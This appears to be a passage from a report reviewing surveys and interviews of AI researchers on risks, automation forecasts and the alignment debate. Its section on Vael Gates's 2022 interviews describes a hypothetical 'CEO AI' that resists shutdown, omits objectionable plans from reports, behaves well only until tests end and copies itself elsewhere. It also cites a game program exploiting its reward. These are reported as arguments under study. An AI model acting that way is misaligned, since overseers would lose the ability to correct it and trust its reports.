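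The item on human values is the closest to Russell's problem, and researchers rated its importance 0.20 lower than the public did. A little under half of that gap seems to reflect stricter scoring in general, because researchers also averaged about 0.09 below the public on the other issues, excluding US–China competition. The item is also a poor measure of concern about existential risk, because it covers anything "safe" or "trustworthy" and the ten-year limit excluded the period many respondents would have considered dangerous. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, which draws on the same survey, Zhang and colleagues report that newly contacted researchers gave human-level machines a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Someone who feared such machines but expected them in 40 years could reasonably have rated alignment as less urgent than safe cars.

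Some ratings varied widely with respondents' backgrounds. Surveillance averaged 2.81 among respondents with a first degree from Europe and 2.10 among those with one from China, though these groups had only 42 and 27 members. Men rated the issues about 0.28 lower than other respondents, after adjustment for which issues they saw and where they had studied and worked. Since 91% of respondents were men, the averages mostly reflect men's opinions.

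### Trust, weapons and publication

Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. The organisations they trusted most had little control over AI development. On a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal), scientific associations such as AAAI averaged 2.12, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74, while OpenAI averaged 1.50, Google 1.35 and Facebook 0.58. Researchers who worked in the United States gave the US military 0.73, less than half the 1.56 that the US public gave it.

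Respondents' distrust of the military was consistent with their answers about military research. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed researchers in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics software. Among those who opposed the weapons work, 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took it up, which came to 31% of everyone asked about weapons. The ratio of these figures suggests that about three-quarters of them were at least somewhat opposed.

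Researchers had recently acted on similar views, though it is easy to say in a survey that one would resign. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software that analyses images, and Google decided not to renew it. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents supported that decision and 9% opposed it. These answers suggest that opposition to autonomous weapons extended well beyond the people who signed the 2015 letter. Yet treaties on such weapons only tied for sixth place in the ratings. Respondents rated almost everything as important, so a view that many of them held strongly did not stand out.

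Respondents also accepted some responsibility for what they published. Zhang and colleagues described a "pre-publication review" for work that might do harm, in which the lead and senior authors would discuss the ethics of publishing for at least an hour and could decide to withhold part of the work. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that research institutions should do this, although only 20% agreed strongly. OpenAI had recently set a prominent example with GPT-2, releasing a smaller version first and waiting eight months to release the full model, citing possible malicious uses. Only 22% of respondents thought that researchers must always share a trained model, while 84% thought that they must always share a general description of their methods.

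### Did support for safety research rise from 47% to 68%?

In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have more priority. In 2019, 68% did. Zhang and colleagues describe this as significant growth, but add that different definitions may explain it. They had rewritten the definition after consulting people who worked on AI safety:

| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Research aimed mainly at minimising AI's potential risks, rather than at improving its capabilities | Research on making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions |
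| Examples | Making algorithms interpretable for the sake of safety; long-term existential risks; formal verification; policy research on spreading AI's benefits | Making algorithms interpretable; robustness to shifted or adversarial inputs; matching the operator's true intentions |
| Who would give it priority | Society | The tech industry, the academic field and governments, for instance |

A researcher who worked on adversarial examples and found talk of extinction silly could have answered "about the same" in 2016 and "more" in 2019 without any change of opinion. The 2016 list of examples included existential risk, and the researcher might have wondered whether robustness counted as safety or as an improvement in capabilities. The 2019 list left out existential risk and included the researcher's own subject.

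The 21-point rise therefore combines a change in opinion, the effect of the new wording, and differences between the people who answered. The two percentages are not enough to determine how large each was. A 2022 summary by Zhang and colleagues also gives a slightly different figure for 2016, 49%.

AI Impacts' 2022 survey is better evidence because the 69% who wanted more priority for safety research were given the 2016 definition. The share who chose "much more" rose from 14% to 33%. Opinion among NeurIPS and ICML authors therefore very probably changed by about 20 points between 2016 and 2022, although the respondents were mostly different people.

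It is much harder to say when support changed. If the new wording had added ten points in 2019, the comparable figure for that year would have been 58%, and support would have grown by another 11 points by 2022. If the wording had added nothing, nearly all the growth would have come before GPT-3. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, adding work on bias to the 2016 examples made no significant difference, which is some evidence that respondents did not read the list closely. But both versions of the list mentioned existential risk, so the result does not show how removing that example would affect responses.

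### Language-processing researchers in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. The survey targeted people who had written at least two papers for ACL venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 were in this group, which had about 6,300 members.

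That is about 5% of the target group, and the respondents were not typical of it. Michael and colleagues advertised the survey on Twitter, on mailing lists and at the ACL conference, and 37% of respondents had heard of it through Twitter. Fifty-eight per cent were in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members, and 8% were in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26% of members. The results are best read as the opinions of a fairly American part of the field that was very active online.

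Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements. They could do so weakly, but there was no neutral option in the middle. The percentages below leave out the few who called a question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to answer. Four statements concerned advanced AI:

- 58% agreed that understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers.
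- 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI.
- 73% found it plausible that automation would change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
- 36% found it plausible that decisions by AI systems would cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use the term as they thought the community should, so some may have had very different machines in mind. Twenty-three per cent thought an economic revolution was plausible but did not think AGI should be a priority, so they, at least, treated the future of work as a separate subject from human-level machines.

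The statement about nuclear war drew many complaints. Some respondents said they would have agreed with something less extreme, and Michael and colleagues infer that 36% understates how many were seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That is reasonable for harm in general, but the figure may overstate concern about the catastrophe the statement described, because someone who puts its chance at 2% can still call it plausible. The statement also covers systems without goals of their own, such as a faulty missile-warning program that starts a war. Other respondents objected to the phrase "decisions made by AI" because people choose the data, design and use of every system.

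Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority in the field (53%). Each group made up about a quarter of the sample, or some 80 people. Michael and colleagues suggest that such respondents may be pessimistic about future technology because existing systems already disproportionately harm people like them. If so, experience of unfair systems made some people more worried about catastrophe, contrary to the common picture of two camps with opposite concerns. However, the survey did not record respondents' reasons, and the correlation between agreement and minority status was weak (0.19, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

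Most respondents were nevertheless optimistic. Eighty-nine per cent thought NLP research had done the world more good than harm, and 87% expected this to continue. Almost a quarter thought both that its future effect would be good and that a catastrophe was plausible. Grace and colleagues found the same mixture of views in 2023, when 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome.

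Respondents were more divided on the ethical questions. Fifty-nine per cent thought it unethical to release a system that people could easily use to do harm, including 74% of women and 53% of men. Sixty per cent thought the carbon footprint of training large models should be a major concern. Only 41% wanted governments to regulate NLP systems, although some said their answer depended on the use. Only a quarter agreed that better data and more accurate models could, in principle, solve the main ethical problems of current systems. Most respondents would therefore apparently have sided with Selbst and colleagues in their criticism of formal fairness.

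### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many people in the target group would agree with each statement. They did this because a young researcher may avoid a topic that most reviewers privately think is important.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
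| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| Ethics can sometimes conflict with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
| Releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 59% | 57% |

Respondents misjudged their colleagues most on scaling. They thought nearly half of them believed in it, when only about one in six did. The sceptical majority now looks too confident, given what larger models later did. Respondents also overestimated their colleagues' faith in technical solutions to ethical problems, so researchers who doubted such solutions may have felt more alone than they were.

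On AGI, by contrast, respondents were about right in guessing that the field was evenly split. Those who kept quiet about AGI therefore probably didn't do so because they wrongly believed everyone else dismissed it, though knowing that half of their reviewers disagreed may have been reason enough. Confidence did not predict accuracy. People who were completely confident in their guesses missed by an average of 21 percentage points, a little more than those who were only slightly confident.

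### One worry each

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, presents the survey behind the widely reported figure of 3%. The team emailed 99,516 authors of papers on AI and related subjects in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. The answers postdate ChatGPT and the extinction warnings of 2023, so they cannot show what researchers thought before November 2022.

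The key question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents wrote whatever they liked, and 3,718 of them wrote something. The team then sorted the answers into about 50 categories. An answer could belong to as many as three of them:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
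| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the last figure as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. It is evidence against the idea that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. But no category reached 11%, and bias scored only about one point higher, which few people would take to mean that researchers were indifferent to bias.

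The shares also depend on how finely the team divided each subject. Separate categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment might each include answers from people with worries like Russell's. Combined with existential risk, these four categories account for at most 12% of answers. The team's four categories for harmful or careless use (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) together account for nearly 25%.

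Many respondents blamed the people who use AI more than the technology or its makers, but in answer to another question, two-thirds agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% wrote about existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who did not. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%).

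O'Donovan and colleagues compared some of the researchers' answers with surveys of the British public. In 2024, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. But when the two groups chose harms from a list, they agreed on the top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters, and that its probabilities show little about the researchers' uncertainty or about other ways of seeing the risks. Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the London team had a response rate of 4%, against 15% for the 2023 survey, and reported no effort to measure non-response bias. The London team gives a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The answers it analysed came from 4.3% of the people it emailed.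 Both criticisms have some merit, but response rates alone probably cannot explain why the two surveys produced opposite headlines about extinction.

### How the question shapes the answer

Rating a risk, judging whether it is plausible and naming one greatest worry are different tasks, so the same people can give answers that seem to conflict. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 36 think there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and the other 64 put it at 0.1%. All of them call anything above 5% plausible. On a scale from 0 to 3, the 36 rate the risk as 3 and the rest rate it as 2. Only four people name it as their greatest worry, because the other 32 of the 36 worry more about misinformation, which they can already see.

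If asked whether a catastrophe was plausible, 36% of these imaginary researchers would say yes. Their average on the scale would be (36 × 3 + 64 × 2)/100, or 2.36, and a question asking for a single worry would produce a figure of 4%. The real results were close to these, at 36%, 2.35 and 3.4%, so one group could give similar answers to all three questions without anyone contradicting themselves. The three real samples may still have held different opinions, since they came from different years and communities and were asked about different dangers. But the gap between 36% and 3% is not evidence that researchers changed their minds.

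Misinformation is a real example of the same effect, in which any particular concern usually looks small when people may name only one. In the autumn 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 8.8% of the London team's respondents wrote about it as their one worry the following summer. For economic inequality, the figures were 71% and 3.8%.

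Scales have the opposite weakness, because respondents can call everything important. In the 2023 survey, more than 30% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about each of the 11 harms. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, such ratings also cannot show whether people thought a harm especially likely or especially terrible. The 2019 ratings are harder still to interpret because the question was about what companies and governments should manage. Zhang and colleagues suspect that US–China competition scored badly partly because researchers doubted that careful management by companies and governments would help.

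Researchers can approve of work on a dozen problems, but most have time to study only one or two. The ratings may therefore better show which research they would welcome from others, while the single worry may better show what they would study themselves.

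## Forecasts of automation and lost jobs

Unemployment was the top near-term risk in the TechEmergence answers, and most speakers at the 2015 NIPS symposium seem to have worried about it. But in 2019 researchers ranked help for displaced workers near the bottom of 13 issues. The few computer scientists who studied the subject mostly tried to estimate how many jobs machines could take. They often worked with economists, who needed help judging what the technology could do.

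### Seventy occupations and a classifier

The best-known estimate came from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which put 47% of US employment at high risk of "computerisation". Carl Benedikt Frey was an economist, and Michael Osborne was an Oxford machine learning researcher who later helped to organise the NIPS symposium. Oxford told REF 2021, a national assessment of British research, that the study's judgement of new technology relied on Osborne's expertise in machine learning.

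Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers began by labelling 70 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks in each job. Drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they gave an occupation a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. Toby Walsh notes in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 37 of the 70 received a 1, and he describes the labellers as a small group. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) puts 70 machine learning experts at the workshop, apparently confusing the number of experts with the number of occupations.

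Frey and Osborne then looked for what made a job hard to automate. From the workshop and the technical literature they chose three "bottlenecks": perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. Nine O\*NET scores, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, measured how much of each an occupation needed. A classifier learned how the nine scores related to the 70 labels. It gives every occupation a number, *f*, and turns it into a probability:

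P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

An *f* of 0 means a probability of 50%, and an *f* of 2 means 88%. The classifier was a Gaussian process, which gives similar values of *f* to occupations with similar scores and moves the probability towards 50% for an occupation unlike any labelled one. Frey and Osborne applied it to 702 occupations and counted those above 70% as high-risk. These occupations employed about 65 million of the 138 million workers covered.

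They tested the classifier 100 times, each time training it on half of the labels and checking it against the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the 1 higher about 89% of the time. This suggests that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but they could still be wrong, because a group that mistakenly believed creative work to be safe would also have labelled jobs consistently and passed the test.

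Walsh's accuracy figures imply that the classifier disagreed with the labellers on about nine of the 70 occupations. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* identifies some of these. The labellers thought machines could not replace restaurant servers, but the model gave servers a 94% chance of automation. They thought machines could replace surveyors, but the model put the chance at 38%. Frey and Osborne had allowed for such disagreements by treating the labels as noisy measurements that the model could correct. Still, the 70 were the occupations the labellers felt surest about, and nobody had labelled the other 632.

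The bottlenecks to automation were the most technical part of Frey and Osborne's forecast. They wrote that programs struggled with social interaction even in pure text, and gave mathematicians as an example of people whose creativity protected their jobs. ChatGPT and the AI-written proofs of 2026 have since weakened both assumptions.

### From 47% to 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, put the American figure at 9%. They matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to American workers in an international survey that asked people what they did at work. They then estimated how the probabilities varied with workers' tasks, education and other characteristics, and used the result to predict a probability for each worker.

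People with the same job title often do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and auditing clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of the clerks worked without teamwork or face-to-face contact. They gave retail salespeople a 92% chance, but only 4% of the salespeople worked without either.

The 70% threshold for high risk makes the difference between occupation-level and worker-level estimates look larger than it is. Suppose an occupation of 100 people has a score of 80%. Frey and Osborne would count all 100 as high-risk. A worker-level estimate might give 85% to the 20 people who work alone and 60% to the 80 who deal with clients. The number at high risk would fall from 100 to 20, but the average risk would fall only from 80% to 65%.

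Part of the drop also comes from the method. Predictions from this kind of model cluster closer to the average than the scores it is fitted to. If the survey's questions about tasks had predicted nothing, every worker would have received about the same middling score, and nobody would have counted as high-risk. The 9% is therefore probably too low, even under the study's own assumptions. Contact with customers also doesn't always protect a job. Frey and Osborne had pointed out that self-service machines had largely replaced cashiers, even though cashiers work face to face.

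In *Automation, skills use and training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini used a finer classification of occupations and stayed closer to the original bottlenecks. According to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018), they found that about 14% of jobs across 32 countries, or over 66 million, were highly automatable. All three estimates are based on the same 70 labels. The economists adjusted for variation in people's work, but they relied on the labellers' opinion of what machines could do.

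None of these figures is a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and did not estimate how many would actually be lost. Arntz and colleagues added that firms adopt technology slowly, that workers switch to other tasks, and that new technology also creates jobs.

Thirteen years into that "decade or two", far fewer than half of American jobs have disappeared. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, which reports on a survey of nearly 200 economists, AI professionals and forecasters, gives the share of adults in the labour force as 62.6%. The median economist expected that share to fall.

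### Researchers against newspaper readers

In early 2017 Walsh asked three much larger groups about the same 70 occupations: authors from AAAI and IJCAI, robotics researchers, and people who had read an article on the news site The Conversation about a program that beat top poker players. He also asked when HLMI would arrive, using Müller and Bostrom's looser definition, which covers most human jobs rather than every task.

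| | Robotics experts | AI experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who classified the jobs | 101 | 200 | 473 |
| Occupations at risk within two decades, average out of 70 | 29.0 | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI (median) | 2065 | 2061 | 2039 |
| Year with a 90% chance of HLMI (median) | 2118 | 2109 | 2060 |

Walsh concluded that society may have more time to prepare than the public fears. The experts were more cautious than the readers, and respondents who expected HLMI later tended to rate fewer occupations as at risk. But the readers were recruited through an article that described Frey and Osborne's study. The readers' median answer was 37 occupations, the same number as in the original labels, so they may partly have been repeating what they had just read.

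The experts considered more than 40% of the occupations to be at risk of automation within 20 years, but they disagreed with one another. The standard deviation among AI experts was 10.8 occupations. If their answers followed a bell curve, roughly two-thirds of them gave a figure between 20 and 42. The average expert and the average reader differed by about half that standard deviation.

### Counting tasks at three conferences

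*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a summer 2018 survey about tasks instead of occupations. The researchers defined a "human task" as anything that people are currently paid to do. A lawyer's job might survive even if AI could do half of its tasks. They approached people at random at ICML and IJCAI in Stockholm and at a joint conference on human-level AI in Prague. They collected 406 email addresses, and 164 people completed the survey.

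The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of these tasks, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecast was a 50% chance that AI systems would be able to do 90% of tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50. People at the Prague conference expected this sooner and were less uncertain, much like the AGI enthusiasts in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw little value in the percentages as quantitative forecasts because the answers covered the entire range of possibilities, even though one of the three questions was about the present. Nobody had a list of every paid task, and respondents had to decide for themselves whether to count kinds of task or hours of work. The longer forecasts also varied widely. For the 90% scenario, the median was 25 years but the mean was 65, because some people gave very distant dates.

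AI may be able to do most tasks but few entire jobs. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and AI has a 90% chance of being able to do each one, independently of the others. The chance that it can do all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Someone can therefore consistently expect machines to take over most tasks and most jobs to survive in some form.

### Every task before every job

In the 2016 survey of NIPS and ICML authors, respondents gave, on average, a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 45 years. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their average forecast reached 50% only after 122 years. These forecasts are inconsistent, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

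The two groups took different routes to the question. One got the definition of HLMI directly. The other first considered particular occupations, then named a job likely to be among the last to go, and only then considered all of them. AI Impacts gives the median answers:

| | Years until an even chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
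| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| All occupations | 90 | 0.01% |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 | 10% |

The two columns contain answers from different people, and the effect appears in both. In the second column, the estimated chance of automating everything is a thousand times lower when the question is about occupations. Respondents also predicted that machines able to do every task would arrive ten years before machines able to do AI research, even though AI research is one of those tasks.

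These results could arise without any individual contradicting themselves. The most likely explanation is that "every task" is abstract, while a list of real jobs reminds people how much a surgeon or a researcher does. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would replace people, although both questions were about what machines could do.

A change of wording moved these specialists' average date from 2061 to 2138, even though the question was about their own subject. They can't have had a firm view about when machines would replace human labour, and most of them probably worked out an answer on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. Their views on the order of events seem firmer, since truck drivers and salespeople came well before surgeons, and surgeons before AI researchers, in both columns. Someone can be unsure of the date and still sincerely worried,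 but such an uncertain date gives researchers little reason to change topic and governments little idea of how soon to act.

### Why the worry produced few methods

Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist from the 2015 symposium, and Tom Mitchell, who had founded Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, wrote a rubric for scoring how well tasks suit machine learning. It was the closest thing to a tool that came from computer science. *Machine Learning Will Change Jobs* (Spice, 2017) describes its 21 criteria. A task is suitable if plenty of data is available and the work consists of quick decisions. Tasks that require dexterity, common sense, long chains of reasoning or a detailed explanation of the result are poor candidates. A program had learned to detect skin cancer from more than 130,000 labelled examples, but dermatologists do much besides examining lesions. Mitchell expected them to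 end up with more time for patients, though he also said, "We don't know how all of this will play out."

In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) extended the rubric to 23 statements and paid people online to rate 2,069 work activities on a scale from 1 to 5. Massage therapists had the lowest score of any occupation, 2.78. Concierges, at 3.9, and credit authorizers, whose work a loan program could take over, were both in the top five. Few if any occupations consisted entirely of tasks suitable for machine learning.

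The rubric's results differ from Frey and Osborne's in other ways. Frey and Osborne's probabilities ranged from 0.003 to 0.99, according to a comparison of such measures in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), whereas most occupations scored close to 3.5 on the rubric. Frey and Osborne found low-paid workers most at risk, but the rubric's scores had almost no correlation with wages. These differences would have made it hard for a researcher who wanted to protect the most exposed workers to identify them.

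The rubric also differs from a fairness measure because a high score is a reason to automate the task, whereas a fairness researcher who finds unequal error rates tries to reduce them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues presented high scores as a sign of where machine learning had the most potential to transform a job. They wanted researchers, managers and entrepreneurs to focus on redesigning jobs, which is mostly a matter for management.

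It is hard to see what a machine learning researcher could have optimised instead. Suppose the designers of the loan program tried to minimise

L(θ) + λJ

where L(θ) is the program's error with weights θ, J is the number of loan officers who lose their jobs, and λ is how much each lost job counts. J depends on wages, the demand for loans, employment law and the bank's managers, and the loan records contain none of these. The one change to θ that might reliably save jobs is to make the program worse at judging loans. Walsh suggested augmenting people instead of replacing them, and researchers can certainly build a program that passes difficult cases to a human and score the two together. But the score would be just as good if the bank kept one loan officer in ten.

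Many people also thought that the subject belonged to other fields. In 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz described the economic risks as going beyond computer science. The research also appeared outside computer science. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published with the American Economic Association, and the rubric later became a project of a digital economy group (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric*). The conference survey was published as *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020) in a journal on technological forecasting.

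This division of labour cannot be the whole explanation, because computer scientists took up discrimination even though it was a subject for lawyers and regulators. They could change a program and measure whether it treated people more equally. On jobs, they could supply expert opinion, and economists then did the remaining work.

Publicity about job losses may have discouraged some people from focusing on them. In *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, an essay for the newsletter of the ACM's AI group, Rahtz (2017) describes starting out convinced that unemployment was by far the most pressing issue, then changing position after considering self-driving trucks. A talented hacker had built a basic self-driving car in about a month, but making one reliable in snow and fog was far harder. Rahtz therefore expected drivers to share the work with machines for a long time and society to get plenty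 of warning. Unemployment was also already receiving a lot of attention. Rahtz decided that autonomous weapons and the poor reputation of research on long-term AI risk were more urgent and perhaps more neglected.

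## Long interviews with 97 researchers in 2022

Rahtz's essay explains one person's change of mind, which a multiple-choice survey cannot do. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, collected more such explanations by interviewing 97 AI researchers over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other five were recommended.

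Email recipients were selected at random, but Gates later recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied. Self-selection favoured friendly people who had time, enjoyed discussing their work or wanted the payment. Of the 97 interviewees, 87 were men, 57 worked in the United States and 38 were doctoral students.

Gates (2022) said in a June talk at Stanford that the invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI. All the interviews took place before several impressive new models came out in April and May. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, which may have made some interviewees more conscious of catastrophe in general.

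### From open questions to a "CEO AI"

In an early conversation, *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), Gates began with a "softball section" about how Duvenaud came to the subject. Gates then asked about the biggest benefits and risks of AI, and what the world would look like in 50 years or more, before turning to advanced AI. Gates pointed out that the field had gone from AlexNet to GPT-3 in about ten years, and asked whether it would ever produce systems general enough to do every current job, such as a "CEO AI" or a scientist AI, and if so, when.

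The last two main questions presented Russell's argument in two parts. For the alignment question, Gates imagined telling the CEO AI to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to express such wishes in mathematics that a machine can optimise. Gates asked what the researchers thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

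Gates also asked about the claim that systems like the hypothetical CEO AI will have an incentive to avoid being shut down, and that this is dangerous. In the example, the AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. If people approve its plans based on a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever might make them object.

Each claim has two parts, so a label of "valid" or "invalid" can't capture the view of someone who accepts only one. When Gates asked the Stanford audience the self-preservation question, one person typed, "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger."

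### What worried them before they heard the arguments

Interviewees named a wide range of risks when asked an open question. Gates's summary of their answers listed bias, privacy, surveillance, programs that nobody can explain, manipulation through social media, military uses, attacks on fragile systems, and misuse by companies and governments. Some interviewees feared that industry would push academics out of the field, or that progress would stall for decades. The summary included neither lost jobs nor human extinction, but it was quick and gave no counts, so some interviewees may have raised both.

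One computational neuroscientist, in *Interview with cvgig* (2022), named government surveillance and military targeting. This interviewee thought society might collapse within 50 years, but much more likely because of climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war than because of AI. According to Gates, most interviewees had not thought about the world 50 years ahead, and many found the question very difficult.

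These answers are the interviews' best evidence of what researchers worried about without prompting. The transcripts contain far more about loss of control than about fairness because Gates soon moved on to advanced AI.

### How many accepted the arguments

Seventy-six per cent of the researchers had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment, though they could not necessarily define either. Seventy-three (75%) said at some point that advanced AI would arrive. Thirty said at some point that it would not, including nine who also gave a date.

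Only 23 of the 97 researchers suggested a date within 50 years. In AI Impacts' survey that summer, the average forecast was a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2060. One likely reason for the difference is that Gates asked about replacing every job and used a chief executive as an example. In the 2016 survey, questions about jobs had produced much later dates than questions about tasks.

Most of those who said "never" could not see how current progress would lead to general AI. Others thought a machine would need a body, human creativity or a design based on a full understanding of the brain. Gates replied that evolution had produced human intelligence, and that engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. The neuroscientist expected general AI to take more than 50 years and warned against extrapolating from recent growth, because every curve that eventually levels off looks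 exponential at first.

Opinion on the two arguments was divided:

| | Alignment | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Called it valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Never called it valid | 40 | 36 |
| No answer | 2 | 6 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |

The last row overlaps with the first because some people called the argument both valid and invalid during the interview. Ninety-five people answered the alignment question, so at least 18 (55 + 58 − 95) did this. The analysis counted them all as accepting the argument. If it had counted only people who never called the argument invalid, the number accepting it would have been at most 37. It is therefore safer to say that the field was split than that a majority agreed.

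### Testing the commonest objections

The most common objection was that people would solve the alignment problem in the normal course of building AI. Companies have good reasons to fix failures that annoy their customers, but weaker reasons to fix failures that hurt other people, and they may get no chance to fix one that appears only after a system has become powerful. Someone also has to do this work, and many interviewees assumed that governments, leading companies or society at large were already handling it.

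Some researchers pointed out that humans are misaligned too, and society survives their quarrels and crimes. Gates answered that most individuals have little power, and that people share a biology and much of their culture, which a machine might not share. The comparison is reassuring only if machines remain about as capable as people. For example, auditors and courts can restrain a dishonest executive because they can understand what the executive did.

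Other researchers trusted testing, which would catch many failures but is less reliable when real conditions differ from the test or when the AI has an incentive to pass. Gates used the self-preservation question partly to answer their objection. A CEO AI that expects people to shut it down for failing a test has an incentive to behave well until the test is over.

Some interviewees thought designers would choose a better objective. But Gates had already told the imaginary CEO AI not to exploit anyone, and the difficulty was expressing that instruction mathematically. The neuroscientist doubted that a society, or even one company, could agree on what the objective should be. Another reply was that alignment need not be perfect. That is true of a bank's loan program, because the bank can correct it next month. For a more powerful system, it depends on whether people can still correct it.

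On self-preservation, researchers also expected humans or other AI systems to monitor the machine. Some said they could physically stop it, or not tell it that anyone could shut it down. Gates replied that a machine able to reason as well as a person would probably work out that it could be shut down, and might copy itself elsewhere before anyone stopped it. These replies assume a very capable machine, and Gates acknowledged that the systems of 2022 did nothing of the kind.

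Gates was more sympathetic to interviewees who said nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. Someone who worried about alignment in the 1950s would have made little progress without knowing about deep learning. This is a good reason to wait if advanced AI is 300 years away, but not if it is 20 years away.

Seventeen people said misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 thought advanced AI was less dangerous than other large-scale threats, such as nuclear war. Both views are compatible with Russell's argument.

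### Differences between subfields

The figures below group people by the subfields listed on their websites and Google Scholar profiles. Some people belong to several groups. The second column shows how many answered the self-preservation question.

| Subfield | People | Never called alignment argument valid | Never called self-preservation argument valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 11 | 58% | 45% |
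| Computer vision | 19 | 57% | 47% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56% | 44% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 30% | 42% |
| Near-term safety and related | 17 | 18% | 29% |
| Inference | 9 | 12% | 22% |

Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train programs with rewards, may have accepted the alignment argument more readily because they had seen programs exploit badly chosen rewards. In the Stanford talk, Gates described a well-known case in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. The "near-term safety" group included people who worked on fairness, privacy and robustness. Most of them accepted the alignment argument, so their concern about existing systems evidently did not make them dismiss concerns about future ones.

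The groups are too small to support much more than that. The gap between vision and reinforcement learning researchers on the alignment argument is 27 percentage points, but with about 19 people in each group, its standard error is about 15 points. The results also depend on who assigns the subfield labels. The share of deep learning researchers who never accepted the alignment argument rose from 35% to 55% when the analysis used people's own descriptions of their work. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates calls the subfield data "chaotic" and advises readers not to trust it.

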